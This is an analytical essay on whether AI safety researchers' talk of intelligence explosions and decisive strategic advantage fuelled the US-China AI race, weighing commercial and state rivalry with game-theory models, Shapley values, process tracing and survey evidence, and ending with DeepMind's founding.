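# Does safety researchers' framing matter to an AI race already driven by commerce?

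## The charge against safety researchers and the reply from commerce

AI governance is the study of how governments, companies and international bodies should manage artificial intelligence. In some of the field's best-known work, researchers consider what would happen if AI systems became far more capable than people and one company or country built them first. Critics say this work has helped to cause the race that the researchers warn about, in which developers hurry and neglect safety because they fear coming second.

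The usual reply is that the race would look much the same if nobody had written about superintelligence. Companies compete for customers and staff, investors want returns, and states want the wealth and military strength that new technology brings.

In this debate, racing means developing AI faster or less carefully than one would choose to if rivals were not doing the same. Many people in American politics and industry believe that their country is already in such a race with China. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote President Trump expressing this view, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", but they see little public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. The dispute about researchers concerns framing, meaning which features of AI they choose to stress and therefore what problem AI appears to pose.

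### Four ideas behind the dispute

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Recursive self-improvement is when AI systems build better successors, which build better ones in turn. Rendall and colleagues think AI coding agents, which now play a crucial part in AI engineering, are arguably an early stage of this process. An intelligence explosion is the rapid rise in capability that would occur once AI systems do the work of improving AI. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) traces the argument for such an explosion to the mathematician I. J. Good in 1965 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2014.

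If companies can hand their research to AI systems, small leads could become large ones. Suppose a company does this three months before its rival, and its research then runs ten times faster. By the time the rival reaches the same point, the leader has done thirty months of work at the old pace. These figures are only an illustration, and the lead would shrink if the rival could copy or steal the results.

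A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals. The LessWrong forum post *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* credits the term to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which requires the lead to be enough for "complete world domination". One common example is a missile defence that makes an enemy's nuclear weapons useless. Rendall and colleagues, however, cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could defeat such a system even if a superintelligence had designed it.

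Securitization means presenting a matter as a threat to survival so that exceptional measures seem justified. In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill requiring companies to safety-test powerful models before release. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". This warning turned a question about testing into one about national strength. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes a general pattern of policy choices with several legitimate answers turning into "binary questions of national survival".

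A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, brings gains through wide use across the economy over decades. Countries benefited from electricity by wiring their factories and homes, and no country "won" it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that this is why scholars tend to reject the label "arms race" for AI as a whole, although they accept that an arms race in military uses of AI could be part of the competition.

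Whether AI is more like electricity or more like a decisive weapon matters a great deal here, because a race has a finish line. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that "there is no GDP race": countries compete to grow, but none reaches a point at which the others have lost for good. People who believe that AI could give a decisive strategic advantage think that competition over AI does have such a point.

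### The charge

Critics say that when researchers write that AI may improve itself quickly and give its first owner lasting dominance, company heads and officials conclude that they must be first. In this account, rivals see them speed up and do the same.

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) was an early warning that talk of an AI race is a source of risk in itself. It also covered the risks of an actual race, including corner-cutting on safety and a greater chance of conflict. The two Cambridge researchers wrote it in November 2017, the year China announced its aim of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. They asked what the research community should do about these risks and looked for ways of describing AI that would encourage collaboration.

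Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh pressed the point much harder in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, which circulated in 2025 and is now a chapter in *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution*, edited by Rangeley and Fairfax. In a passage quoted by Rendall and colleagues, he writes that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He calls it dangerous because it could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. In another passage, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), he finds it "plausible" that AI will at some point let a leader consolidate its advantage indefinitely, but he regards the claim that two superpowers are already competing for that advantage as fiction.

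"US-associated actors" covers many people who have never worked on safety. Paul Triolo makes a narrower charge in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025). He argues that Bostrom's early papers indirectly seeded the idea of controlling AI as a strategic technology, that AI safety researchers then drew attention to computing power as a point of control, and that a think tank with funding from the same circles helped turn the idea against China. But Triolo also says that Bostrom discussed decisive advantage in connection with open and closed development, and that great-power rivalry came in later. If so, somebody else added the rivalry that links the research to the race.

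A simple two-player game shows the effect of the added belief. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use it to set out the case for racing, which they reject. If both hold back, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing is the better choice whatever the other side does, since 4 beats 3 and 2 beats 0, so both race and get 2 each instead of 3.

The 0 stands for being dominated. Suppose instead that coming second were survivable, because the loser could catch up, and score it at 2.5 (only the order of the numbers matters). An actor whose rival races would then do better to stay out. It would still gain by racing against a rival that held back (4 against 3), and ordinary commercial ambition is enough to explain that temptation. Critics blame researchers for presenting second place as domination (the 0), and defenders answer that the reward for racing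 while a rival holds back (the 4) was always there.

It is fairly well documented that officials took up the ideas. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, reports that "short timelines", "fast takeoffs" and "decisive strategic advantage" became popular in US policy circles after the release of ChatGPT, and that fear of irreversible dominance partly drove the Biden administration's policy on chips. This doesn't establish whether the same officials would have acted differently without that vocabulary. The evidence that China has responded by racing to AGI is much weaker. Rendall and colleagues say only that it may feel compelled to race if the story takes hold.

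The lesson that racers drew also differs from what many researchers wrote. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and conclude that racing for it is self-defeating because a race raises the risks of great-power war and of losing control of the AI. According to Amadori and colleagues, people who expect the first developer to dominate and people who expect extinction largely agree on how fast AI will improve, but disagree on a single assumption, whether anyone could control the result. A reader who accepts what this literature says about speed and dominance but ignores the loss of control will want to race. Researchers may bear some responsibility for a misreading they could have foreseen, but that is a weaker accusation than having recommended the race.

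### The reply

Much of the best support for the reply comes from people who dislike racing. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh noted that the rhetoric "reflects real shifts in strategy", as companies fought over a limited pool of talented researchers and states announced ambitious goals. In a talk on racing and cooperating (2019, in *AGI*), Ó hÉigeartaigh listed several simultaneous competitions, including those for research talent, business applications, emerging markets and military uses. None of these requires a belief in an intelligence explosion, since a company already has reason to hurry if it expects a competitor to release a better product soon.

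The same is true of some formal work on states. *Safety Not Guaranteed* analyses when a country will deploy a risky technology before learning how to make it safe. In the model, this depends on how hostile the competitors are and how close they are in capability. A laggard facing a moderately hostile rival waits until it has caught up, while one close behind a bitter enemy takes the risk of deploying early. Researchers' framing could matter here only by changing one of those conditions, for instance by making the rivals more hostile.

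Investors are a more awkward part of the reply, because stories about AI's power can help attract their money. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) describes how stories about AGI and global dominance justify aggressive investment, citing Stargate, a $500 billion plan to build AI infrastructure, as an example. The Nature editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* similarly argues that the image of an all-powerful machine suits technology firms because it attracts money and weakens the case for regulation.

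Investors do push the race along, as the reply holds. But Amadori and colleagues quote a pitch deck in which the AI company Anthropic told investors that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". This is the argument from an intelligence explosion, presented to investors. Where such a pitch brought in the funding, investor demand and researchers' framing are not separate causes. The reply is stronger where investors were paying for expected software sales, which they would have wanted regardless of that framing.

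Rivalry between states over a general-purpose technology is perhaps the strongest part of the reply. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* distinguishes military victory from economic victory, and likens the latter to a race to secure oil. A government that thinks this way wants its own companies to supply the world's chips and software, and it can want this without any view on whether AI will improve itself. An analyst at the Lowy Institute holds a similar position. He takes AI seriously and doubts that anyone will gain a decisive advantage, but still wants the United States and China each to "win the AI future".

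Critics and defenders disagree partly about what the word "race" means. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reserve it for a contest that somebody can finally win, so they would not call commercial competition a race, and in 2025 they did not think a race to AGI had begun. Under a looser definition, rivals are in a race if they make each other faster or less careful, so commercial competition is enough.

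### Who counts as a safety researcher

The phrase "safety researchers" often merges three groups, and the verdict shifts with the group.

Governance academics and think-tank staff write the papers. This group includes Bostrom, but also Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, who have spent years arguing against the race framing. Blaming the whole group therefore means blaming some of the main people who made the charge. The group's influence is also indirect, since an academic paper changes a race only if somebody with money or power acts on it.

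The wider safety community and its funders have more direct ways to influence AI development. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes and now called Coefficient Giving, funded two think tanks that advised on AI and China, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and RAND. It also supported a fellowship that placed AI specialists in Congress and federal agencies, and gave OpenAI a $30 million grant. These facts come from the publication Transformer, whose main funder is the same foundation. If the charge includes this wider group, it covers appointments and money as well as ideas.

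Heads of AI companies use the same concepts while competing in the race themselves. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warned in 2017 that a US-China race could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". In an essay in The Cairo Review, Triolo contrasts this warning with Amodei's later support for winning the race to AGI. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, Newport criticizes the staff of such companies, arguing that people who think humanity's fate depends on winning will care less about the damage they do on the way.

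If these executives count as safety researchers, then safety researchers clearly contributed to the race, because their companies are competing in it. The reply from commerce also makes much less sense, since Anthropic's competition with OpenAI would not be the same without Amodei's ideas. If only the academics count, the effect is smaller and harder to trace. People also move between the groups. Jack Clark, for example, worked on an influential 2018 report about malicious uses of AI and later co-founded Anthropic.

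### What the framing might have changed

"Causing the race" can mean at least five things, and the reply does better on some than on others.

| Outcome | What commerce and state rivalry explain without the researchers | Where the researchers' framing could still count |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a race exists | Firms compete for staff and customers; states compete for economic gain | Belief in a finish line makes second place look like defeat |
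| How fast it runs | Investors pay for growth | The promise of an unassailable lead may bring money sooner |
| Who takes part | Large technology companies already have capital and computing power | Worried founders and donors may create or support additional companies |
| How far states join in | Governments back valuable industries and buy military technology | Fear of permanent domination may justify export bans or a crash programme |
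| How much safety is cut | Testing costs time and money | Fear of losing may excuse haste; fear of losing control may encourage care |

Transformer reports that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". The administration he serves still promises to win the AI race. Officials can evidently talk of a race without sharing the researchers' central belief, as the reply from commerce implies. But the belief does seem to affect what a government does. Officials who expected the first country with AGI to dominate tried to keep advanced chips from China, while officials who doubt this have been more willing to sell American hardware abroad.

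It is unclear whether safety researchers' framing has made AI development more or less safe. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) argues that an AI race makes technical precautions less likely, whether the race is "a mere narrative or a harsh reality". But warnings about superintelligence have led governments to look harder at the companies building it. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* complains that governments now set up frontier-AI taskforces and draft risk templates for hypothetical systems while neglecting present harms. That complaint about priorities may be fair, but the taskforces and templates are also evidence that the researchers' framing produced some oversight, which one would have to weigh against any haste it caused.

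## How to estimate one cause's share in a race with many causes

Critics and defenders of the researchers both make claims about a hypothetical world in which companies and states developed AI but nobody had written about intelligence explosions or decisive strategic advantage. The counterfactual effect of a cause is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Courts make a similar comparison when they ask whether a harm would have occurred "but for" the defendant's act.

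### When each cause would have been enough

The but-for test works well when an outcome has one cause. It fails when several causes are each enough to produce the outcome alone, which is called overdetermination. *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) illustrates this with two campers who each fail to put out a campfire. The fires merge and destroy a hunting lodge. Either fire alone would have destroyed it, so neither camper counts as a cause under the test.

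The argument that commerce would have driven the race anyway can go wrong in the same way. Suppose commercial competition, state rivalry and researchers' framing would each have been enough to start an AI race. The race would have started without the framing, so the framing's counterfactual effect is zero. But the counterfactual effect of commerce is also zero, because rivalry or framing would have started the race without it. Anyone who clears the researchers of responsibility on these grounds must also clear the investors.

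Some legal scholars use a looser test, which counts something as a cause if it is a "necessary element of a sufficient set" of conditions. Rosaria's fire, the dry forest and the wind were together enough to burn the lodge, but the forest and the wind alone were not. Her fire therefore counts as a cause, and by the same reasoning so does framing in the overdetermined race. But the test only determines whether something is a cause, and the dispute about researchers is largely about how much they contributed.

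The Shapley value, from game theory, does give an amount. It divides an outcome among causes by averaging what each adds over every order in which they could arrive. In the overdetermined race, whichever cause arrives first starts the race and the others add nothing. Three causes can arrive in six orders, and each comes first in two of them, so each has a Shapley value of one third. *Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) applies the rule to Newton and Leibniz, who invented calculus at about the same time. Either man would have invented it without the other, so each receives half the credit.

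Very different situations can give a cause a share of one third, so we cannot tell from the share alone whether the researchers could have stopped the race. If the race needed all three causes, removing any one would have prevented it, yet the Shapley value of each would still be one third, because each completes the set in two of the six possible orders.

### An invented example with graded effects

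Real causes usually make an outcome stronger or weaker. The numbers below are invented scores, from 0 to 100, for the intensity of a race under every combination of the three causes.

| Causes present | Race intensity (invented) |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Framing | 5 |
| State rivalry | 20 |
| Commerce | 60 |
| State rivalry and framing | 35 |
| Commerce and framing | 75 |
| Commerce and state rivalry | 85 |
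| All three | 100 |

Removing framing from the full set lowers the intensity from 100 to 85, so its counterfactual effect is 15 points. Its Shapley value is its average contribution over the six possible orders of adding the three causes. Framing adds 5 points in the two orders where it comes first and 15 in the other four, whether it follows commerce (60 to 75), rivalry (20 to 35) or both (85 to 100). The average is 70 divided by 6, or about 11.7 points.

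The same procedure gives commerce about 64.2 points and state rivalry about 24.2, and the three shares add up to 100. The counterfactual effects are 65, 25 and 15, which add up to 105. The sum exceeds 100 because some of the intensity depends on two causes being present together, and the counterfactual test counts that part once for each cause.

In this example, framing adds only 5 points alone but 15 alongside other causes. The difference reflects the assumption that talk of decisive advantage most affects people who already have a commercial or military reason to compete. That seems reasonable, but we have observed only one of the eight combinations, so every other number in such a table has to be a judgement.

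Some of those judgements matter more than others. If commerce and rivalry alone would have produced an intensity of 97 instead of 85, the counterfactual effect of framing falls from 15 points to 3. Its Shapley value falls only to about 7.7, because the average still includes orders in which framing arrives before commerce or rivalry. People who say the race would have happened anyway are in effect arguing for a number like 97. Even if they are right, framing could still have a noticeable Shapley share.

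Shares also depend on how one counts the causes. Sempere imagines a charity that sends vaccination reminders and a government that vaccinates people. The charity gets credit for 250,000 vaccinations if the government counts as one body, but only about 45,000 if it counts as ten indispensable agencies. In the overdetermined race, splitting commerce into companies and investors lowers framing's share from a third to a quarter without changing the race itself. Anyone who quotes a share should therefore list the causes counted.

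### Which number answers which question

The counterfactual effect is the right number for making decisions. A researcher deciding whether to publish needs to know what would change if they held back and everyone else carried on. But the 15 points in the example overstate what silence could achieve now, because they compare the actual world with one in which the ideas never spread, and company heads and officials have already absorbed those ideas.

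The Shapley value is better for dividing responsibility after the event. It avoids the conclusion that everyone is innocent because everyone was replaceable. Ferey and Dehez stress that someone can contribute to a harm without being necessary for it.

A person's share of the blame can differ from their causal share. *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* discusses a two-step process in American tort law, which apportions a loss first by causation and then by responsibility. The paper shows that a weighted Shapley value corresponds to this process. Applied to AI, the second step would let us assign less blame to a researcher who warned against racing than to an executive who urged it, even if their words had the same effect.

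Sempere thinks the Shapley value should guide decisions as well. In his example, Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. They can pay for a joint project that needs both of them and produces 15 units of benefit, or for separate projects that produce 10 units each. If they go by counterfactual effect, both will prefer the joint project, because each can claim all 15 units, although separate projects would produce 20 in total. If they go by Shapley value, both will prefer the separate projects, which give them 10 each instead of 7.5.

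This is a good objection to adding up people's counterfactual claims. But if Bob has already committed his money to the joint project, Alice achieves more by joining him (15) than by acting alone (10). They need to decide together, comparing the effect of one joint decision with that of another.

The distinction matters for AI governance because researchers can also act alone or as a group. Sempere imagines ten people who each release a copy of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with the first release doing all the damage. Each can truthfully say that the damage would have happened without them, but together the ten could have prevented it. Similarly, one academic who declined to write about decisive advantage would probably have changed very little, but it doesn't follow that the field as a whole had little effect.

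### How beliefs change spending in a contest

A table of invented intensities doesn't show how an idea would make anyone compete harder. Economists have a standard model of how hard rivals compete, called a contest, which Corchón surveys in *The theory of contests*. Several rivals each decide how much to spend competing for a prize. In the simplest version, which goes back to Gordon Tullock, a rival's chance of winning equals its share of total spending.

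There are n rivals for a prize worth V. If one rival spends x and all of them together spend X, an extra dollar raises that rival's chance of winning by (X − x)/X². The rival keeps spending more until this increase, multiplied by V, equals one dollar. When the rivals are identical, X equals nx, so each spends V(n − 1)/n² and together they spend V(n − 1)/n. Two rivals competing for a prize of $100 spend $25 each, or $50 in total.

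Framing can affect the race by changing how much rivals think the prize is worth. If both come to believe it is worth 10% more, they spend 10% more. Fear of domination has the same effect as hope of riches, because rivals respond to the gap between winning and losing.

Framing can also add a rival. Going from two rivals to three raises total spending by one third, from V/2 to 2V/3, even though each rival spends a little less (about 22 instead of 25 for a prize of 100). By this measure, a researcher who persuades one worried person to start a competing laboratory adds more to the race than one who persuades everybody that AI is worth 10% more.

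The two effects can combine, since a bigger prize attracts entrants. In Corchón's model of free entry, people join a contest until they would do equally well elsewhere. In the Tullock version, the number of rivals is the square root of the ratio of the prize to what each could earn elsewhere. A prize worth four times those outside earnings supports two rivals, who spend twice the outside earnings in total. A prize worth nine times the outside earnings supports three rivals, who spend six times the outside earnings in total. Total spending therefore triples when the prize grows by a factor of 2.25.

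The model gives less support to the idea that one side's belief is enough to make the other spend more. If one of two rivals comes to value the prize at 110 while the other still values it at 100, Corchón's formulas for unequal rivals imply that the first raises its spending from 25 to about 27.4 and the second lowers its spending from 25 to 24.9. The second would spend more only if it also came to think the prize was larger, perhaps because it took the first rival's spending as a sign of that. A claim that American talk of decisive advantage drove China to race therefore needs evidence about beliefs in China.

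The effect of framing also depends on whether it convinces a company that AI is immensely valuable or that the company itself is destined to build it. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris (2025), in *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests*, study rivals who value the prize (V) correctly but overrate the effect of their own efforts. This overconfidence always draws more entrants, but its effect on spending depends on the number of rivals. In the simplest version of their model, two rivals who each think their effort counts double spend less than realistic ones (0.22V instead of 0.25V each), because both believe they are comfortably ahead. With five rivals, the same error raises spending from 0.16V to 0.22V each.

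These results predict the direction of an effect better than its size. Spending on data centres and chips can show that a race sped up, but not how much of the prize companies saw came from researchers' framing and how much from expected sales.

### How beliefs change safety

A race can also get more dangerous without anyone spending more. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly drawn capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds its AI first. The winner's safety level is the probability that its project succeeds rather than ending in disaster.

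Two further settings matter for framing, enmity and what the teams know about each other's capability. Enmity measures how much a team minds losing. At enmity 0 a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at enmity 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. Here n is the number of teams, e is enmity, and μ is the range of capability, which shows how much skill counts compared with risk-taking. The paper's formulas give the following results when μ is 1.

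| Teams and enmity | Chance of disaster if no team knows any capability | Chance of disaster if every team knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% |
| Three teams, enmity 1 | 67% | 75% |

Knowledge raises the danger because a leader who sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead, and enmity does so by making losing seem worse. Someone who believes that the first country to build superintelligence will permanently dominate the others has an enmity close to 1. So critics can use the model to give a plausible account of how framing could make AI less safe, even if commerce alone determines the number of competitors.

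The paper is also a good example of the literature that critics blame, since Bostrom co-wrote it and it assumes that the first AI will be very powerful. But it recommends building trust between nations, sharing technology and merging projects.

Extra competitors are also dangerous in more recent models. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), companies divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are spread over more companies, more goes into speed. Above a critical number of companies, they all keep racing even though the expected value of reaching AGI has become negative. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a company whether it took part or not, so it "may as well participate". A company in this model can therefore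 keep racing even if it believes every warning about AI.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) leaves more room for warnings to help. In its model, two companies continually choose how fast to develop AI, while safety advances at a fixed rate. Once the more advanced company gets ahead of safety, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The companies weigh racing at full speed against pacing, which means deliberately slowing gains in capability so that safety work can keep up.

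Suppose profits grow by 10% a year if both companies race and by 5% if both keep pace with safety. Racing gains them five percentage points of growth, so it is no longer worthwhile for the pair once the equivalent constant risk of disaster exceeds 5% a year. Even then, each company may still be tempted to race alone. Fudenberg and Koh find that, of the two patterns, only racing is stable when the risk is low, only pacing is stable when it is high, and both are stable in between.

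At those intermediate risks, each company's best course depends on what it expects the other to do. A widespread belief that rivals will never slow down could then keep a race going, even if the prize and the technology stayed the same. Warnings about disaster would discourage racing if they convinced companies that the risk was high.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain when companies can hide their progress, whereas Armstrong and colleagues find that information adds to the danger. The findings differ because teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose their safety level once, while companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model can watch each other and respond, which makes breaking away less attractive.

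Experiments with people give some support to the idea that rivals' behaviour matters. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired up participants who chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe move gained 1.5 steps instead of 1 and earned more immediately, but it increased the chance that a winner would suffer a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

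The two researchers' preregistered predictions failed. People made as many unsafe moves when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In further analyses of 338 participants, people were more likely to make an unsafe move after their opponent had made one. In one of the fuller statistical models, the odds were about 1.9 times as high, with the model's other terms at their reference values. Being behind also tended to encourage unsafe moves. These patterns emerged only after the planned tests had failed, so they need to be replicated. The experiment is evidence about rivalry rather than framing, because every group received the same account of what the race was about.

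### Causes that only change the date

A cause may only make something happen sooner, in which case whether it would have happened anyway depends on the year being considered. Suppose fear of AI leads someone to found a company in year 5, and commercial interest would have led someone else to found a similar one in year 8. In year 6, such a company exists only because of the fear. By year 10, one would have existed without the fear, though the industry has had three extra years of such a company's work.

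Whether developing AI sooner does harm depends on what else would have happened in the meantime. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety advances with time, so speeding up capability leaves safety behind. If safety advances at half the speed of unrestrained development, and capability is one year of full-speed work too far ahead, development must pause for two years for safety to catch up. The harm is smaller if safety researchers learn mainly by studying the most advanced systems, because their work then speeds up too. That researchers merely accelerated AI development is therefore a weak defence on its own.

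### Process tracing

Models can show how framing might matter, but showing that it did requires evidence about particular decisions. Process tracing tests a causal claim within one case by looking for the evidence we would expect if each rival explanation were true. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera set out its best-known tests in *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* (1997). The tests differ in how much we learn from finding a piece of evidence and how much we learn from failing to find it.

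A hoop test is one that a claim must pass to remain plausible. For example, if researchers' framing influenced an official's decision, the official must have encountered the idea beforehand, directly or through an adviser. Evidence that they hadn't would nearly rule out the claim, but evidence that they had would prove little, since many people read things that don't change their minds.

A smoking-gun test is a search for evidence that would be hard to explain if the framing had made no difference. An example would be a private memo that recommends a policy because the first country with AGI would dominate the rest, and rejects a cheaper policy that would have served ordinary commercial interests. Not finding such a memo would be much weaker evidence against the framing's influence, because most decisions leave no such document.

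The table shows what happens to someone who starts out thinking it 20% likely that framing mattered. All the figures are invented.

| Test | Chance of the evidence if framing mattered | Chance if it did not | Belief after finding it | Belief after a good search fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop: the official knew the idea beforehand | 95% | 50% | 32% | 2% |
| Smoking gun: a private memo relies on it | 30% | 2% | 79% | 15% |

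These figures follow from Bayes' rule, a formula for how far evidence should move a belief. Tasha Fairfield and Andrew Charman apply the rule to historical and political case studies in *Social Inquiry and Bayesian Inference* (2022). The size of the change depends on how much more likely the evidence is under one explanation than under its rival. For example, a 20% prior belief that framing mattered is odds of 1 to 4. Evidence that is three times as likely if framing mattered raises the odds to 3 to 4, which is a probability of 3/7, or about 43%. That is a large change, but it is still more likely than not that framing made no difference.

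A second piece of evidence of the same strength would raise the belief to about 69% if it were independent of the first. Two officials who repeat a phrase from the same briefing count as one piece of evidence.

The hard part is judging the ratio. A chief executive who announces that the first company to reach AGI will be impossible to catch might believe it, but would have reason to tell investors so either way. The ratio is therefore close to one, and the statement is very weak evidence. What people say in private, or against their own interests, is usually more informative. Stating the claim exactly also helps. "Framing mattered" might mean that it created a company, doubled a budget or brought a decision forward by a month, and each of these should have left different evidence.

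### Experiments, surveys and other evidence

A survey experiment gives randomly chosen groups different messages and compares their answers. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019) reports one on the AI arms race with American respondents. One message quoted a senior security official and urged heavy investment to stay ahead of China. Another quoted Elon Musk and warned that an arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war. The third gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people. A comparison group read no message.

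Respondents then said whether the United States should invest more in military AI and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China. Most of the messages changed their answers little, but the warning with the Musk quotation lowered agreement with military investment by 27%. This goes against a simple version of the charge, since a warning about a race reduced support for racing. The Hawking version had no comparable effect, so the wording or the speaker may have mattered as much as the warning.

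An important limitation of the experiment is that everyone, including the comparison group, first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning, so the appeal to stay ahead of China may have added little. The messages also concerned military competition, not an intelligence explosion, and ordinary respondents don't decide how fast AI companies move. An experiment more relevant to the dispute would give officials or executives an account of AI that either described it as a general-purpose technology or stressed decisive advantage, and then ask them to set a budget.

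Framing can affect views on AI policy on topics other than the race. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, showed a representative sample of 2,142 people in the United States positive or negative messages about AI's environmental effects. Positive messages reduced support for regulation and increased support for subsidies. This makes it more credible that stressing some features over others can influence policy preferences, but it doesn't show how strongly race framing does so.

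Ordinary opinion polls cannot settle the matter, because pollsters don't assign respondents to different messages. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 37% of 2,000 Americans gave US leadership in AI the highest importance rating. People who knew more about AI applications tended to rate US leadership as more important, but they were no more worried about Chinese leadership. This suggests that the worry came from general attitudes to China. In a Pew Research Center (2026) survey of 3,488 adults, 22% thought it not too important or not at all important for the United States to lead.

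The answers also depend on the alternative the question offers. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports an April 2026 survey that made voters choose between AI safety and staying ahead of China. Most preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. Many people evidently want their country to be ahead, but not if that means weaker safety rules.

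Framing experiments on AI models cannot replace evidence about executives, though they are cheap and can be run at any time. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had models play the same race game as Fernández Domingos and Han's participants. In some prompts they wrote that rival companies do better through mutual restraint, and in others that the companies gain only at each other's expense. The results varied from model to model, and some models recalled the rules well but lost track of the state of the game. Even relabeling the possible answers could change later moves.

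Text analysis traces an idea's spread through speeches, laws and company documents. It can show when a distinctive phrase such as "decisive strategic advantage" first appeared in a government and who had used it before. Broader phrases are much less useful. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who argued in 2025 that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" and not to burden developers with European-style rules. This is race framing, but someone who had never heard of Bostrom could have said it, so counting mentions of an "AI race" would wrongly credit it to safety researchers. Even a speaker who did borrow a phrase may have used it only to justify a decision already made.

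Event studies compare what happened just before and just after a dated event with what would otherwise have been expected. Economists often apply them to share prices, including those of AI companies around calls for a slowdown. The method suits surprises, but ideas about an intelligence explosion spread over decades, so there is seldom a day to start measuring from, and other news may arrive in the same week. Share prices also reflect expected profits, which can rise without any company becoming more careless.

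Expert elicitation means asking informed people for probabilities. One could ask former officials and employees how likely a decision would have been without the framing, or have them fill in a table like the invented one above. The answers are most useful when people give them separately and include a range, but they are still opinions about a situation nobody has observed. The people who know most about a decision usually took part in it, and many of them have reputations to protect.

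### Questions to put to each case

Spending data, documents and testimony vary from one episode to the next, but the same questions apply to all of them.

1. Who acted? The answer should name the people who founded the company, approved the money or signed the rule. It should also say which feature of the race they changed: its existence, speed, participants, state involvement or safety.

2. What had they read, and what did they say? Evidence that they knew the researchers' ideas before deciding is the least one should expect. Private reasoning deserves more weight than public speeches, especially where it favours a choice that commerce or state rivalry would not have recommended.

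3. Who else would have acted? A rival company with money and staff ready, or another official already preparing the same policy, lowers the counterfactual effect. It does not by itself reduce the contribution to zero.

4. When would they have acted? If the alternative was a similar decision a year later, the framing accounts for one year, and one then has to ask whether that year left safety work further behind.

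## The founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

Some of the critics' best evidence comes from the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Founders of all three companies already knew the arguments about superintelligence, and some cited them as a reason for starting their company. The arguments reached them mostly through the wider safety community, although Bostrom's academic work influenced OpenAI.

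### DeepMind and the Singularity Summit

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer, is now the best-known advocate of the view that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, but in 2001 he started a mailing list whose topics included "strategies to accelerate the Singularity" (roughly, an intelligence explosion). In Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse*, the philosopher Émile Torres describes what followed. Yudkowsky founded an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, in 2006 with the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel. Shane Legg, who had posted on the mailing list, and Demis Hassabis spoke at the 2010 summit, shortly before they founded DeepMind in London with Mustafa Suleyman.

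The summit led DeepMind's founders to their first big investor, Thiel. According to Millicosm's *Book Review*, which summarizes *The Infinity Machine*, Mallaby's (2026) history of DeepMind, Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel. Hassabis had been preparing for a year. Business Insider, drawing on The New York Times, reports that he won Thiel's attention with a remark about the different strengths of the bishop and the knight in chess, and that Thiel invested about $2.25 million. Torres gives the sum as $1.85 million.

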